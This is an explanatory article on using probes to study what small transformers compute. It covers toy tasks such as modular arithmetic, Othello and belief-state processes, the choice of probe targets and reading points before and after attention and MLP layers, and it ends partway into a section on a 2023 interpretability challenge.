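# Probing small transformers to find out what they compute

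## What a probe reads in a small transformer

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the internal activations of another neural network. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The weights of the network under study stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe predicts the quantity well on examples outside its training data, the activations contain information about that quantity in a form that a model of the probe's kind can extract.

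Researchers use probes to look for the steps a network follows, because training leaves no description of them. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, starts with random weights, and an optimisation procedure adjusts these until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the steps that produce those outputs. A transformer that adds correctly might use something like the schoolbook method, a method that no person would think of, or a large table of memorised cases, and researchers often cannot tell which from its answers alone. In a large language model it is hard to say what the right steps would be, which is one reason to start with small transformers and toy tasks.

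### Toy tasks

A toy task is an artificial problem with an exact rule for the right answer. A standard one is addition modulo 113, where the input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They then worked out the algorithm the network had learned. The network maps each number to points on circles, as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and adds the angles with trigonometric identities.

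When a task follows an exact rule, researchers can label its intermediate steps as well as its answers. In the balanced bracket string ([{}]), for example, the number of open brackets after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and a short program can compute these labels for any number of strings. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose brackets for this reason in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Darade and Thorat (2026) make the same case for arithmetic in *Represented Is Not Computed*, arguing that researchers can rarely specify tasks in natural language and vision precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm.

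For an arithmetic task, we can write out and compare different algorithms that a model might use. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer model to compute (a² − b²) mod 113. There are at least two ways to do this, subtracting b² from a² or multiplying a + b by a − b. For a = 7 and b = 5, the first gives 49 − 25 = 24 and the second gives 12 × 2 = 24. An algorithm's intermediates are the quantities it calculates on the way from input to output, such as a² or a + b. These two algorithms have different intermediates, so probing the model's activations can distinguish between them. Probes recovered a² and −b² almost perfectly after the attention layer and failed on a + b and a − b.

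*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) defines an intermediate as a quantity that the transformer uses during its computation. Whether the transformer uses the quantity is usually in dispute, so a definition that doesn't require use is safer. In the paper's own example, a model is given only x₁, y₁ and x₂ and must predict y₂, where y = wx for some hidden w. It could compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it could compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. The second method never computes w, although w defines the task.

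The list of candidates may also be incomplete. Few people would have listed rotation around a circle as a way to add two numbers. Findings from toy tasks may not hold at larger scale, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their findings on two-layer models do.

### One transformer block

A transformer first turns each token (a digit, a bracket, a move in a game) into a vector of fixed length, usually with some information about the token's place in the sequence. The modular-addition model has vectors of 128 numbers. From there on, every token position carries its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. One block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, the plain kind of neural network):

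```
r_mid  = r_pre + Attention(r_pre)
r_post = r_mid + MLP(r_mid)
```

Here r_pre is the stream as it enters the block, r_mid is the stream between the two layers, and r_post is the stream as it leaves, which serves as r_pre for the next block. A reading point is where a researcher takes the activations for a probe. It can be any of these three points or the output of one layer before it is added to the stream. Notation varies between papers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses x_pre and x_mid, while the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses h and h′.

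Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads. For a given position t, each head scores t against every position s that it may draw on (in most of these models, t itself and everything before it), converts the scores into weights α that sum to 1, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions:

```
Attention(r)_t = sum over heads of  W_O · ( sum over s of  α_ts · W_V · r_s )
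```

The matrices W_O and W_V are fixed after training, and the weights α change with the input. The inner sum is the only place in the block where the vector at one position affects the vector at another.

The MLP works on each position separately:

```
MLP(r)_t = W_2 · ReLU(W_1 · r_t + b_1) + b_2
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this nonlinearity lets the MLP compute products and other combinations that a linear map cannot. The MLP uses the same matrices at every position, and its only input at position t is r_t.

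In Lepori and colleagues' task, the input is the sequence a, b, P, where P is always the same token, and the model gives its answer at the position of P. Before attention, the vector at P encodes only that token and its position. It is identical for all 12,769 inputs, so no probe that reads r_pre there can do better than guessing. After attention, r_mid at P may contain information about a and b. Any processing the MLP then does on that information happens only at P.

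The two equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers. The modular-addition model doesn't use it, but Sharma and colleagues' bracket models normalise the stream after each addition, so their vector after a layer is not simply the old vector plus the layer's output.

### Fitting a probe and scoring it

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the frozen model on many inputs and saves the vector h at one reading point and one token position. The rules of the task give the value that the probe should predict for each input, its target. The simplest probe is linear:

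```
prediction = W · h + b
```

When the target is a label, a softmax turns the result into probabilities. The researcher chooses W and b to minimise the error on one part of the data, without updating the model, and scores the probe on another part. Nonlinear probes replace W with a small neural network.

For labels the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. What counts as a good accuracy depends on the number of labels and how common each one is: 50% is no better than coin-tossing for two equally common labels, and remarkable for 113. For numbers the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe's predictions explain:

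```
R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)
```

Take four held-out examples.

```
true values:  2  4  6  8
predictions:  3  4  6  7
```

The mean of the true values is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If the same numbers were treated as class labels, the accuracy would be 50%, since two of the four predictions are exactly right.

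R² has a maximum of 1. It is 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean and negative for one that does worse. Negative values are common in published plots, though they can look like mistakes. Correlation can be high even when R² is negative. Predictions of 12, 14, 16 and 18 for the example above correlate perfectly with the true values, but their R² is −19. Sharma and colleagues found positive correlations but negative R² on bracket strings unlike those their probes had trained on. The probes still ranked the depths roughly in order.

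### From image classifiers to small transformers

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) dates the first probing studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network. In ResNet-50, probe error on the image's category fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last group of layers, decreasing at almost every step. Probe error also fell along the layers of a handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random, from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score evidently does not require a trained model.

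Many language researchers took up the method over the following years. Belinkov's main criticism of this work is that a probe is trained separately from the model it reads and for a different purpose, so a high score does not show that the model uses the information. Early studies had mostly assumed that it does. Five years after Belinkov, Barez and colleagues still list this problem among the method's limits and recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for other tests.

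*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced probes to the study of small transformers. It probed Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello with legal moves. The model never receives a picture of the board, but nonlinear probes could recover the state of each square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives their error as 1.7%, against 26.2% on a randomly initialised copy. Linear probes performed close to random. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The 2025 study extended the work to seven families of models and also supported the view that the models represent the board internally.

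### Three claims about one square

People use probing results to support three claims that differ in strength. The first is that a quantity is decodable at some point in the model, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations there on held-out data. The second is that a particular layer wrote the quantity, meaning that the layer's output made it newly decodable for that kind of probe. The third is that the model uses the quantity, meaning that changing it inside the model changes the output as the candidate algorithm predicts.

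A single square of the Othello board, A4, can illustrate all three. Let the target be whether A4 is empty. Each input token is a move and names a square. A disc can change colour but never leaves the board, so A4 is empty if and only if the token A4 has not occurred. At a later move, that information is at earlier positions in the sequence, and only attention can move it to the current one.

Nanda and colleagues tested a linear probe on 1,000 Othello games. It read r_mid in the first block and correctly classified squares as empty or not empty 98.9% of the time.

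At r_pre in the same block, the accuracy was 76.8%. Most of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the particular game. A rule that uses only the move number, calling all 60 playable squares empty in the first half of a full game and filled in the second half, would be right 75% of the time. Accuracy rises to 98.9% across the attention layer, so this layer wrote the information, at least in the form a linear probe can read. The weights support this, because when someone plays a square, first-layer heads write vectors that point nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite.

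The qualifier "for a linear probe" matters most when the layer is an MLP. Alain and Bengio pointed out that processing never adds information about the input and can only put it in a more convenient form. In a transformer this holds for all positions taken together, but attention can bring a single position information from other positions. An MLP can't do this, because r_post at a position depends only on r_mid at that position, so I(z; r_post) ≤ I(z; r_mid) for any quantity z, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If a linear probe scores higher after an MLP than before it, the MLP has changed the form of the information.

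None of this shows that the model uses the information that a square is empty. To test that, Nanda and colleagues ran an intervention, a change to the activations while the model is running. In 1,000 test positions, they picked a square with a disc on it and added the "empty" direction to the residual stream. If the model uses emptiness, its predicted moves should then be the legal moves on a board without that disc. Measured against that altered board, the predictions had an average of 2.73 errors before the edit and 0.02 after it. This shows that the model does use emptiness, but the edit acted on every layer, so it does not show that the copy written by the first attention layer is the one the model uses.

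All three claims hold for the Othello square, but they don't always hold together. Sharma and colleagues could decode nesting depth from their bracket models, but removing the directions their probes had found hardly changed performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse in small vision transformers that count objects, where some middle-layer activations influence the answer even though probes can barely decode the count from them.

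Papers obscure these differences by using the word "computed" for different claims. In the title of Darade and Thorat's paper, it means "used". Their model represents the steps of a formula, but the route they tested does not carry those steps to the output. Lepori and colleagues conclude from probe scores after each layer that the attention layer "computed" a² and −b², meaning that it wrote those values. Nanda and colleagues report that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes its legal moves before the board. Here "computes" means "makes decodable", since they compare the earliest layers at which each can be read off correctly.

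## Choosing the quantities and writing them as targets

Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide what it should predict. For a toy task, researchers usually write down every algorithm they can think of that gives the right answers, list the intermediate quantities each one computes, and keep those that only one algorithm needs. They then have to write each quantity as a target, in numbers or in labels. A probe can fail either because the model doesn't contain the quantity or because the researcher wrote it in the wrong form.

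### Two ways to compute a² − b²

The two algorithms that Lepori and colleagues compared for (a² − b²) mod 113 differ in their intermediates:

| Algorithm | Steps | Intermediates that only it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the squares | square a and b, then add a² and −b² | a², −b² |
| Multiply the factors | add and subtract a and b, then multiply the results | a + b, a − b |

Both algorithms start from a and b and end with the same answer, so decoding a, b or the answer would not be evidence for one over the other. That leaves four targets, all remainders modulo 113. Some tasks have more than two candidate algorithms. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote down three for a transformer that predicts the motion of an oscillator.

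The model has one block with four attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers and an MLP with 512 neurons. Lepori and colleagues trained it on 60% of the possible pairs, and it answered the other 40% perfectly. They then trained linear probes, and nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, on the residual stream at the position of P, where the model gives its answer. They also used circuit probing, a method of their own that looks for a subset of a layer's weights whose output groups the inputs by the target. These are the accuracies after the attention layer:

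| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

A probe that guessed would be right about 1% of the time on a + b and just under 2% of the time on a², because each nonzero square comes from two numbers.

After the MLP, all three methods did worse on a² and −b². The MLP only adds to the residual stream, so its output must have obscured or cancelled part of the signal the probes had used. This fits the first algorithm, which doesn't use the squares after subtracting them.

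The two failures are better evidence about the algorithm than the two successes. Because a² depends only on a, a probe can predict it from any clear copy of a, whether or not the model computes a². A model that multiplied a + b by a − b would also have to bring a and b to the position of P, and a² might well be decodable there too. In another model from the same paper, trained on (a² + b) mod 113, a linear probe decoded b² with 100% accuracy, although the task doesn't involve b².

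The sum a + b depends on both tokens, and a linear probe cannot always get it right from separate copies of the two. Suppose the attention layer had only copied a and b to the position of P. A linear classifier would then give each label c a score of the form u_c(a) + v_c(b) and choose the label with the highest score. For a fixed a, the correct label takes each of the 113 values once as b varies, and the same holds for a fixed b. Summed over all pairs, the correct label's score therefore equals the average score of all the labels. If the correct label always had the highest score, its total would be larger. Perfect accuracy from a linear probe on a + b would therefore have shown that the model had combined a and b. Perfect accuracy on a² does not show this, because a² depends only on a.

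The failures are evidence against the second algorithm only if that algorithm would have made a + b and a − b available where the probes were placed. If the MLP computed and used both quantities internally without including them in its output, probes before and after it could miss them.

Lepori and colleagues also ran a transfer experiment, which does not depend on where in the model a probe is placed. They trained the original model further on a² mod 113 and, separately, on (a + b) mod 113, and compared it each time with a model that started from random weights. If the original model worked with squares, it should learn a² faster than the new model and a + b more slowly, and they found both. The slower learning matters because earlier training might speed up learning on any similar task, which would explain only the result on a². A plausible reason for the slower learning is that some different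 numbers, such as 7 and 106, have the same square modulo 113. A model that uses only squares can treat them as the same number, but it must distinguish them to add them correctly to b.

### Tracking a series of reshuffles

Two algorithms can compute the same intermediate quantity in different layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses this difference to study how transformers follow a row of objects through a series of reshuffles. Each input token is a permutation, an instruction for rearranging the objects. At every position the model must output the state, the arrangement produced by all the permutations so far. With three objects there are 6 possible states, and with five there are 120. The sequences were 100 permutations long. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a pretrained 12-layer language model, so they are much larger than the arithmetic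 models.

The paper sets out four candidate algorithms, including a sequential, a parallel and an associative one. The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer. The parallel algorithm finds all the states within a fixed number of layers. The associative algorithm multiplies neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on, which works because a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). After layer l of the associative algorithm, each position holds the product of the last 2^l permutations.

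The fourth algorithm, called parity-associative, computes parity separately from the rest of the state. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. To find the parity of a state, a model only has to count the odd permutations so far, and their order doesn't matter. The algorithm does this in a few early layers and works out the rest of the state associatively.

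These algorithms predict different probe scores at each layer:

| Algorithm | Share of the 100 states decodable after layer l | Parity of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l/100 | rises with the state, or stays at chance |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 2^l/100 | rises with the state, or stays at chance |
| Parity-associative | 2^l/100 | all, after a few layers |

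After layer 5, for example, a sequential model would have finished 5 states and an associative model 32. The associative algorithm finishes all 100 after seven layers, since 2⁷ = 128.

In every model, the accuracy of a linear probe for the state rose roughly exponentially with depth. This counts against the sequential and parallel algorithms, but the other two would both produce the same curve, and only parity can distinguish them. In some models a linear probe could decode parity in early layers, well before the state, while in others it could do so only at the final layer or not at all. Li and colleagues found both kinds even among models that differed only in the order of their training data. Patching, in which they replaced activations in one run with activations from another, divided the models into the same two groups.

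In three-object models of the parity-associative type, a probe for the state gave the correct answer a probability of about one third around the second layer. This fits the algorithm especially well, because three of the six states have each parity, so one would expect that probability if the activations held only parity. Li and colleagues still describe the predicted patterns as necessary rather than sufficient. A model that follows one of the algorithms must show its pattern, but an algorithm nobody has written down could show it too.

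In some models, a linear probe never decodes parity even though the state determines it, because the probe has to separate the even states from the odd ones with a single flat boundary. If the six states are the corners of a hexagon, alternately even and odd, a linear classifier with six labels can identify every corner, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones. In the three-object parity-associative models, the states instead form a triangular prism, with the even states at one end and the odd states at the other, so a plane separates them. A linear probe's failure on parity therefore reflects how the model arranges the states, and the activations may still determine parity completely.

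### Belief states and next-token predictions

When the data are partly random, an algorithm's intermediates may be probabilities. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state (or stays where it is), with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but can work out how likely each state is. These probabilities make up the belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it with each new token x:

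```
new belief = η · T(x) / (sum of the entries of η · T(x))
```

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

Mess3 is a family of such processes with three hidden states and three tokens. For one version, which Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used in their experiments, the first two updates on the sequence 0, 1 are:

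```
before any token:   0.33  0.33  0.33
after token 0:      0.60  0.20  0.20
after token 1:      0.32  0.51  0.17
```

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3. They then fitted a linear regression from its final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the three probabilities. The true beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the regression reproduced it closely. The fit was about as good when they trained the regression on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

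There is a rival explanation. The model's training objective is to predict the next token, so the next-token probabilities must be available somewhere in the model anyway. In Mess3 these are almost the same target as the belief. For the version above, working through the matrices gives:

```
probability that the next token is i  =  0.26 + 0.22 · (belief in the matching state)
```

In Mess3, a linear probe can account for the scaling and shift between beliefs and next-token probabilities, so it gets exactly the same R² on either target. Probing a model trained on Mess3 therefore cannot show whether the model represents beliefs or only next-token predictions, even if the probe recovers the fractal clearly.

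Separating beliefs from next-token predictions requires a process in which different beliefs lead to the same prediction. The 2024 paper used Random-Random-XOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that the last token was the first bit of a group. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that first bit was, but the observer's belief still depends on it, because the first bit determines how the third will depend on the second. A model that kept only its next-token predictions would lose that difference.

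Shai and colleagues again fitted a regression to the beliefs, then measured the distances between its outputs for different beliefs. These distances matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and those between the next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The evidence comes from the first figure, because the second mostly reflects the process itself. Any probe that reproduces the beliefs well will give distances unlike those between the predictions. The regression worked only on the activations of all layers joined together, not on those of any single layer.

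*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a related gap between beliefs and predictions in large language models that read sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes decoded the belief state well, but the models' predictions matched a lower-order (shorter-memory) approximation of the process. The activations therefore seem to hold predictive information that the outputs only partly reflect.

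The right target can also depend on where in the network the activations are read. Piotrowski and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before, but a single attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. They worked out that the best it can do under that restriction is to add a separate correction for each earlier token, with the corrections shrinking with distance. In the version of Mess3 above, each further step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The resulting predictions form a different fractal from the true beliefs. They found this fractal in the residual stream between attention and the MLP, while the fractal of true beliefs appeared only after the MLP. The match was close for the middle range of one of Mess3's parameters and weaker outside it.

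*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing the belief as a target. The researchers ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token. A joint belief over all combinations of hidden states would need 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. Over training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the activations' variance fell to about 10, which supports using separate beliefs. Each belief in these processes corresponds one-to-one with a next-token distribution for its part of the token, so the experiment does not test whether beliefs are a better target than next-token predictions.

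A high score on belief states does not by itself show that a network does Bayesian updating, even when the target is well chosen. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), linear regression on an untrained network gave an R² of at least 0.83, and training raised this to at least 0.998. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes and found an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, with no reliable advantage over an untrained transformer. A probe that received only the last four tokens did as well or better. In processes like these, the belief depends mostly on the last few tokens, which a network can retain without doing any Bayesian updating.

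### One number written in three ways

In the modular-addition model of Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), each number is a set of points on circles. This makes it a good case for seeing how much the form of a target matters. Suppose that a model represents a, a whole number from 0 to 112, as a single point on a circle:

```
h = (cos θ, sin θ),   where θ = 2πka/113
```

The frequency k is a whole number, and as a goes from 0 to 112 the point travels around the circle k times. Because 113 is prime, the 113 values of a give 113 different points for every k from 1 to 112, so h determines the value of a.

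The obvious target is the integer a itself. To find how well a linear regression on h can predict it, take all 113 values as equally likely. The cosine and sine then both have mean 0 and variance 1/2, and they are uncorrelated with each other. In that case R² is the sum of their squared covariances with a, divided by half the variance of a:

```
variance of a          = (113² − 1)/12 = 1064
covariance with cos θ  = −1/2
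covariance with sin θ  = −(1/2) · cot(πk/113)

R² = 6 / ((113² − 1) · sin²(πk/113))  ≈  6/(π²k²)   for small k
```

Summing a·e^(iθ) over all values of a gives 113/(e^(2πik/113) − 1), a standard result. Dividing by 113 gives a complex number whose real and imaginary parts are the two covariances. The last step uses sin x ≈ x for small x.

For k = 1, R² is only 0.61 because 112 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, and no linear function of h can reproduce the drop from 112 back to 0. For k = 5, the point goes around the circle five times as the integer rises from 0 to 112, and R² falls to 0.02.

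If the target is instead the pair (cos θ, sin θ) at the correct frequency k, the regression is perfect, because the target is h itself. It is also perfect at frequency 113 − k, which gives the same circle in mirror image. At any other frequency R² is 0, because cosines and sines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers. A researcher who doesn't know k can try all 56 distinct frequencies.

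The third option is to treat the 113 numbers as labels. Let θ_c be the angle that belongs to the number c, and give each label this score:

```
score of label c  =  cos θ_c · cos θ + sin θ_c · sin θ  =  cos(θ − θ_c)
```

The score is linear in h and highest when c = a, so this classifier is always right. But on a circle of radius 1, the correct label scores only 0.0015 higher than the next-highest labels, so small errors in h could change the answer. With noisy activations, using several circles at different frequencies would make mistakes much less likely.

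| Target | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The integer a | R² = 0.61 | R² = 0.02 |
| Cosine and sine at frequency k | R² = 1 | R² = 1 |
| Cosine and sine at an unrelated frequency | R² = 0 | R² = 0 |
| 113 labels | accuracy up to 100% | accuracy up to 100% |

With several circles, the R² values for the integer add up, but the total is still small if the frequencies are high. Five frequencies between 10 and 56 give at most about 0.03. A researcher who used only the integer as a target would conclude that the model had kept almost nothing of a, when it had kept everything.

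The same choice arises for the sum of two numbers. With w = 2πk/113, the trigonometric identity behind the model's algorithm is:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)
```

The left side is a good target for the sum because it separates "the model has both numbers" from "the model has added them" more cleanly than most targets do. Each product on the right side multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Over all pairs, the target is uncorrelated with every function of a alone and every function of b alone, so linear regression on separate copies of the two numbers gives an R² of exactly 0. Once the model has formed the products and the difference between them, the regression gives an R² of 1.

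Labels are the safer choice when the form is unknown, though they aren't always safe, as the black-or-white labels in Othello showed. Success with them is also less specific, because a linear classifier can succeed on many arrangements other than a circle. For vectors of 128 numbers, a classifier with 113 labels has more than 14,000 weights, compared with 256 for the cosine and sine. It also can't distinguish a target from the same target with its labels renamed. The 100% that Lepori and colleagues report for −b² would have been 100% for b² as well, because each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. The score does show that the activations separate the inputs according to the square of b. Because the probes used labels, a mismatch between integers and circles can't explain why they failed on a + b.

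### When there is no candidate algorithm

When nobody can write down a plausible algorithm, or none of the candidates fits, *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find quantities worth testing. Without choosing a quantity in advance, the researcher looks for other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. The activation probably represents what these inputs have in common, and probably leaves out or encodes only faintly what varies among them.

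There are usually too many possible inputs to check them all, so they train a second transformer, the decoder, to generate inputs that might have produced a given activation. They run each generated input through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the given one. In the counting task described below, they kept inputs whose distance was at most 10% of the length of the given activation vector. This check removes any false inputs that a poor decoder generates, though the decoder can still miss relevant ones.

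One of their test cases is a transformer that counts letters. It has two layers, with one attention head per layer. Given `ggkgkp|g:`, it should answer 3, because g occurs three times before the bar. The model was right on 99.53% of test inputs. In the first layer, the g after the bar attends to the earlier g's, which suggests that the counting happens there.

Huang and colleagues then compared the activations at that g before and after the first MLP, using an input in which g occurs three times. Before the MLP, all the inputs with similar activations had g as the letter to count, but their counts differed, and some with four g's were closer to the original than one with three. After the MLP, only inputs with three g's remained within the limit. In the second layer, the colon attends to the g and copies the result. Inputs with similar activations at the colon still had a count of three, but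 many had a different letter to count, so the model had kept the count and largely discarded the letter.

A researcher can write these observations as ordinary targets: the letter and the count at the position after the bar, and only the count at the colon. Huang and colleagues tested the proposed route by patching, replacing attention outputs with those from an input that differed in one letter. The two outputs on that route accounted for the whole effect on the answer. They also report that the full algorithm is somewhat more complicated than this outline.

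A probe might decode the count well both before and after the first MLP, which would give a different picture from InversionView's. An MLP can only change the form of the information at a position, so the count must already have been there in some form, and a probe can pick out a faint direction and scale it up. InversionView's result depends on how far the whole activation moves when the count changes and on the distance threshold the researcher chooses. It shows that the MLP made the count more prominent, but finding out whether the count was already decodable before the MLP still requires training a probe there.

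## Choosing where to read, before and after attention and the MLP

A researcher can train one probe before a layer and another after it, but how to interpret a rise or fall in accuracy between them depends on the kind of probe and on whether the layer is attention or an MLP.

### What each layer can change

An attention layer can raise a probe's score in two ways. It can bring in information from other positions or, since each position also attends to itself, change the form of information already there. It is usually clear which has happened in the first block, where r_pre holds only the current token and its position. If the target depends on an earlier token and a probe predicts it well from r_mid, attention must have brought that information in. In later blocks, r_pre may already hold information from the whole sequence, so a higher score after attention may be due only to a change of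 form.

An MLP can only change the form of the information already present at r_mid. A probe that could represent any function and had unlimited training data would never score higher after the MLP than before it, because it could compute the MLP itself from r_mid. Real nonlinear probes are limited and sometimes do score higher after the MLP. When that happens, the probe failed to decode some information at r_mid, and a larger hidden layer or more training examples should narrow the gap.

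These facts also make it easy to check for mistakes in the code. For example, in the arithmetic task with the inputs a, b and P, if a probe meant to read at the position of P before the first attention layer does better than guessing, it is reading from the wrong layer or position.

Showing that information is absent is harder than showing that it is present. Lepori and colleagues (2023) tried to find where in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural becomes available at the position where the model predicts the verb. Circuit probing did better on the MLPs after attention layer 6 than on earlier ones. Since MLPs work on one position at a time, the researchers suggested that the information was in the residual stream after that attention layer but not before. However, their linear probes decoded it early in the network and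 stayed at ceiling in later layers. The information must therefore have arrived sooner, in a form that circuit probing could not detect in the earlier MLPs.

The data-processing inequality is the principle that processing never adds information. Alain and Bengio illustrated its limits by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump, a file printed as rows of digits. The hex dump contains more information, but only the picture would let a person react in time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the inequality to probes of language models, and two papers a year later argued that researchers should measure something else. *Conditional probing* (2021) concluded that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information, and instead measured how well functions from a chosen family, such as linear models, predict the target. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic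 Probing* (2021) proved that the inequality fails for an observer who has to learn from a limited set of examples, because processing can make data more informative to that observer. The original inequality still holds, and *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies it to every layer of an MLP, noting that a network may lose relevant information as it moves its input towards the target.

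### A worked example with two bits

Take a model that must output the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Bit a is at an earlier position, bit b is at the current one, and all four combinations are equally likely. To keep the arithmetic small, let the residual stream have only three numbers:

```
r_pre  = (0, b, 0)
r_mid  = (a, b, 0)     attention has copied a from the earlier position
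r_post = (a, b, c)     the MLP has added c = ReLU(a + b − 1)
```

These are the values for each input:

| a | b | XOR | c | a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe at r_pre can read only b. The XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is, so every probe there is right half the time.

At r_mid both bits are available, but linear regression still fails completely:

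```
mean of a, b and XOR       = 1/2 each
covariance of XOR with a   = 1/4 − (1/2)·(1/2) = 0
covariance of XOR with b   = 1/4 − (1/2)·(1/2) = 0
```

The 1/4 is the mean of a times XOR, a product that equals 1 for only one of the four inputs. Because both covariances are zero, the best regression ignores a and b and always predicts 1/2. Its squared errors add up to 1, as do the squared distances of the true values from their mean, so R² = 0.

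A linear classifier does slightly better. It calculates a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + v and answers 1 when the score is positive. To be right every time, it needs positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and no positive score for (0, 0) or (1, 1). But both pairs of scores have the same sum:

```
s(0,1) + s(1,0)  =  w₁ + w₂ + 2v  =  s(0,0) + s(1,1)
```

The left side would have to be positive and the right side could not be, so no linear classifier gets all four right. The score a + b − 0.5 gets three right and is wrong only for (1, 1), an accuracy of 75%.

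A trained probe may not reach even that. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, has its lowest loss on these four inputs when both weights are zero and each answer has a probability of 1/2. The probe's measured accuracy would then depend on chance imbalances in the training sample.

A probe with one hidden layer needs only two hidden units to be right every time:

```
ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)
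```

The second unit computes the same function as the MLP. After the MLP adds c to the stream, a linear probe can use a + b − 2c, which equals the XOR exactly.

These are the best possible scores at each reading point, including the output of each layer alone:

| Reading point | Contents | Linear regression, R² | Linear classifier | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_pre | b | 0 | 50% | 50% |
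| Attention output | a | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| r_mid | a, b | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| MLP output | c | 0.33 | 75% | 75% |
| r_post | a, b, c | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Attention brought in the missing bit, and the MLP put the answer into linear form. A researcher who used only linear regression would find no change across attention and would attribute the whole gain to the MLP. With only the nonlinear probe, the whole gain would appear at attention and the MLP would seem to do nothing. The nonlinear probe's 100% at r_mid doesn't mean that the model has computed the XOR by then, because the probe computes it itself.

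### The 2023 interpretability challenge

A trained network can divide the work in much the same way. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a one-layer transformer and challenged other researchers to find the rule behind its training labels and the mechanism it had learned. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by a fixed token, and its output is 0 or 1. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* credits the solution to Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn.

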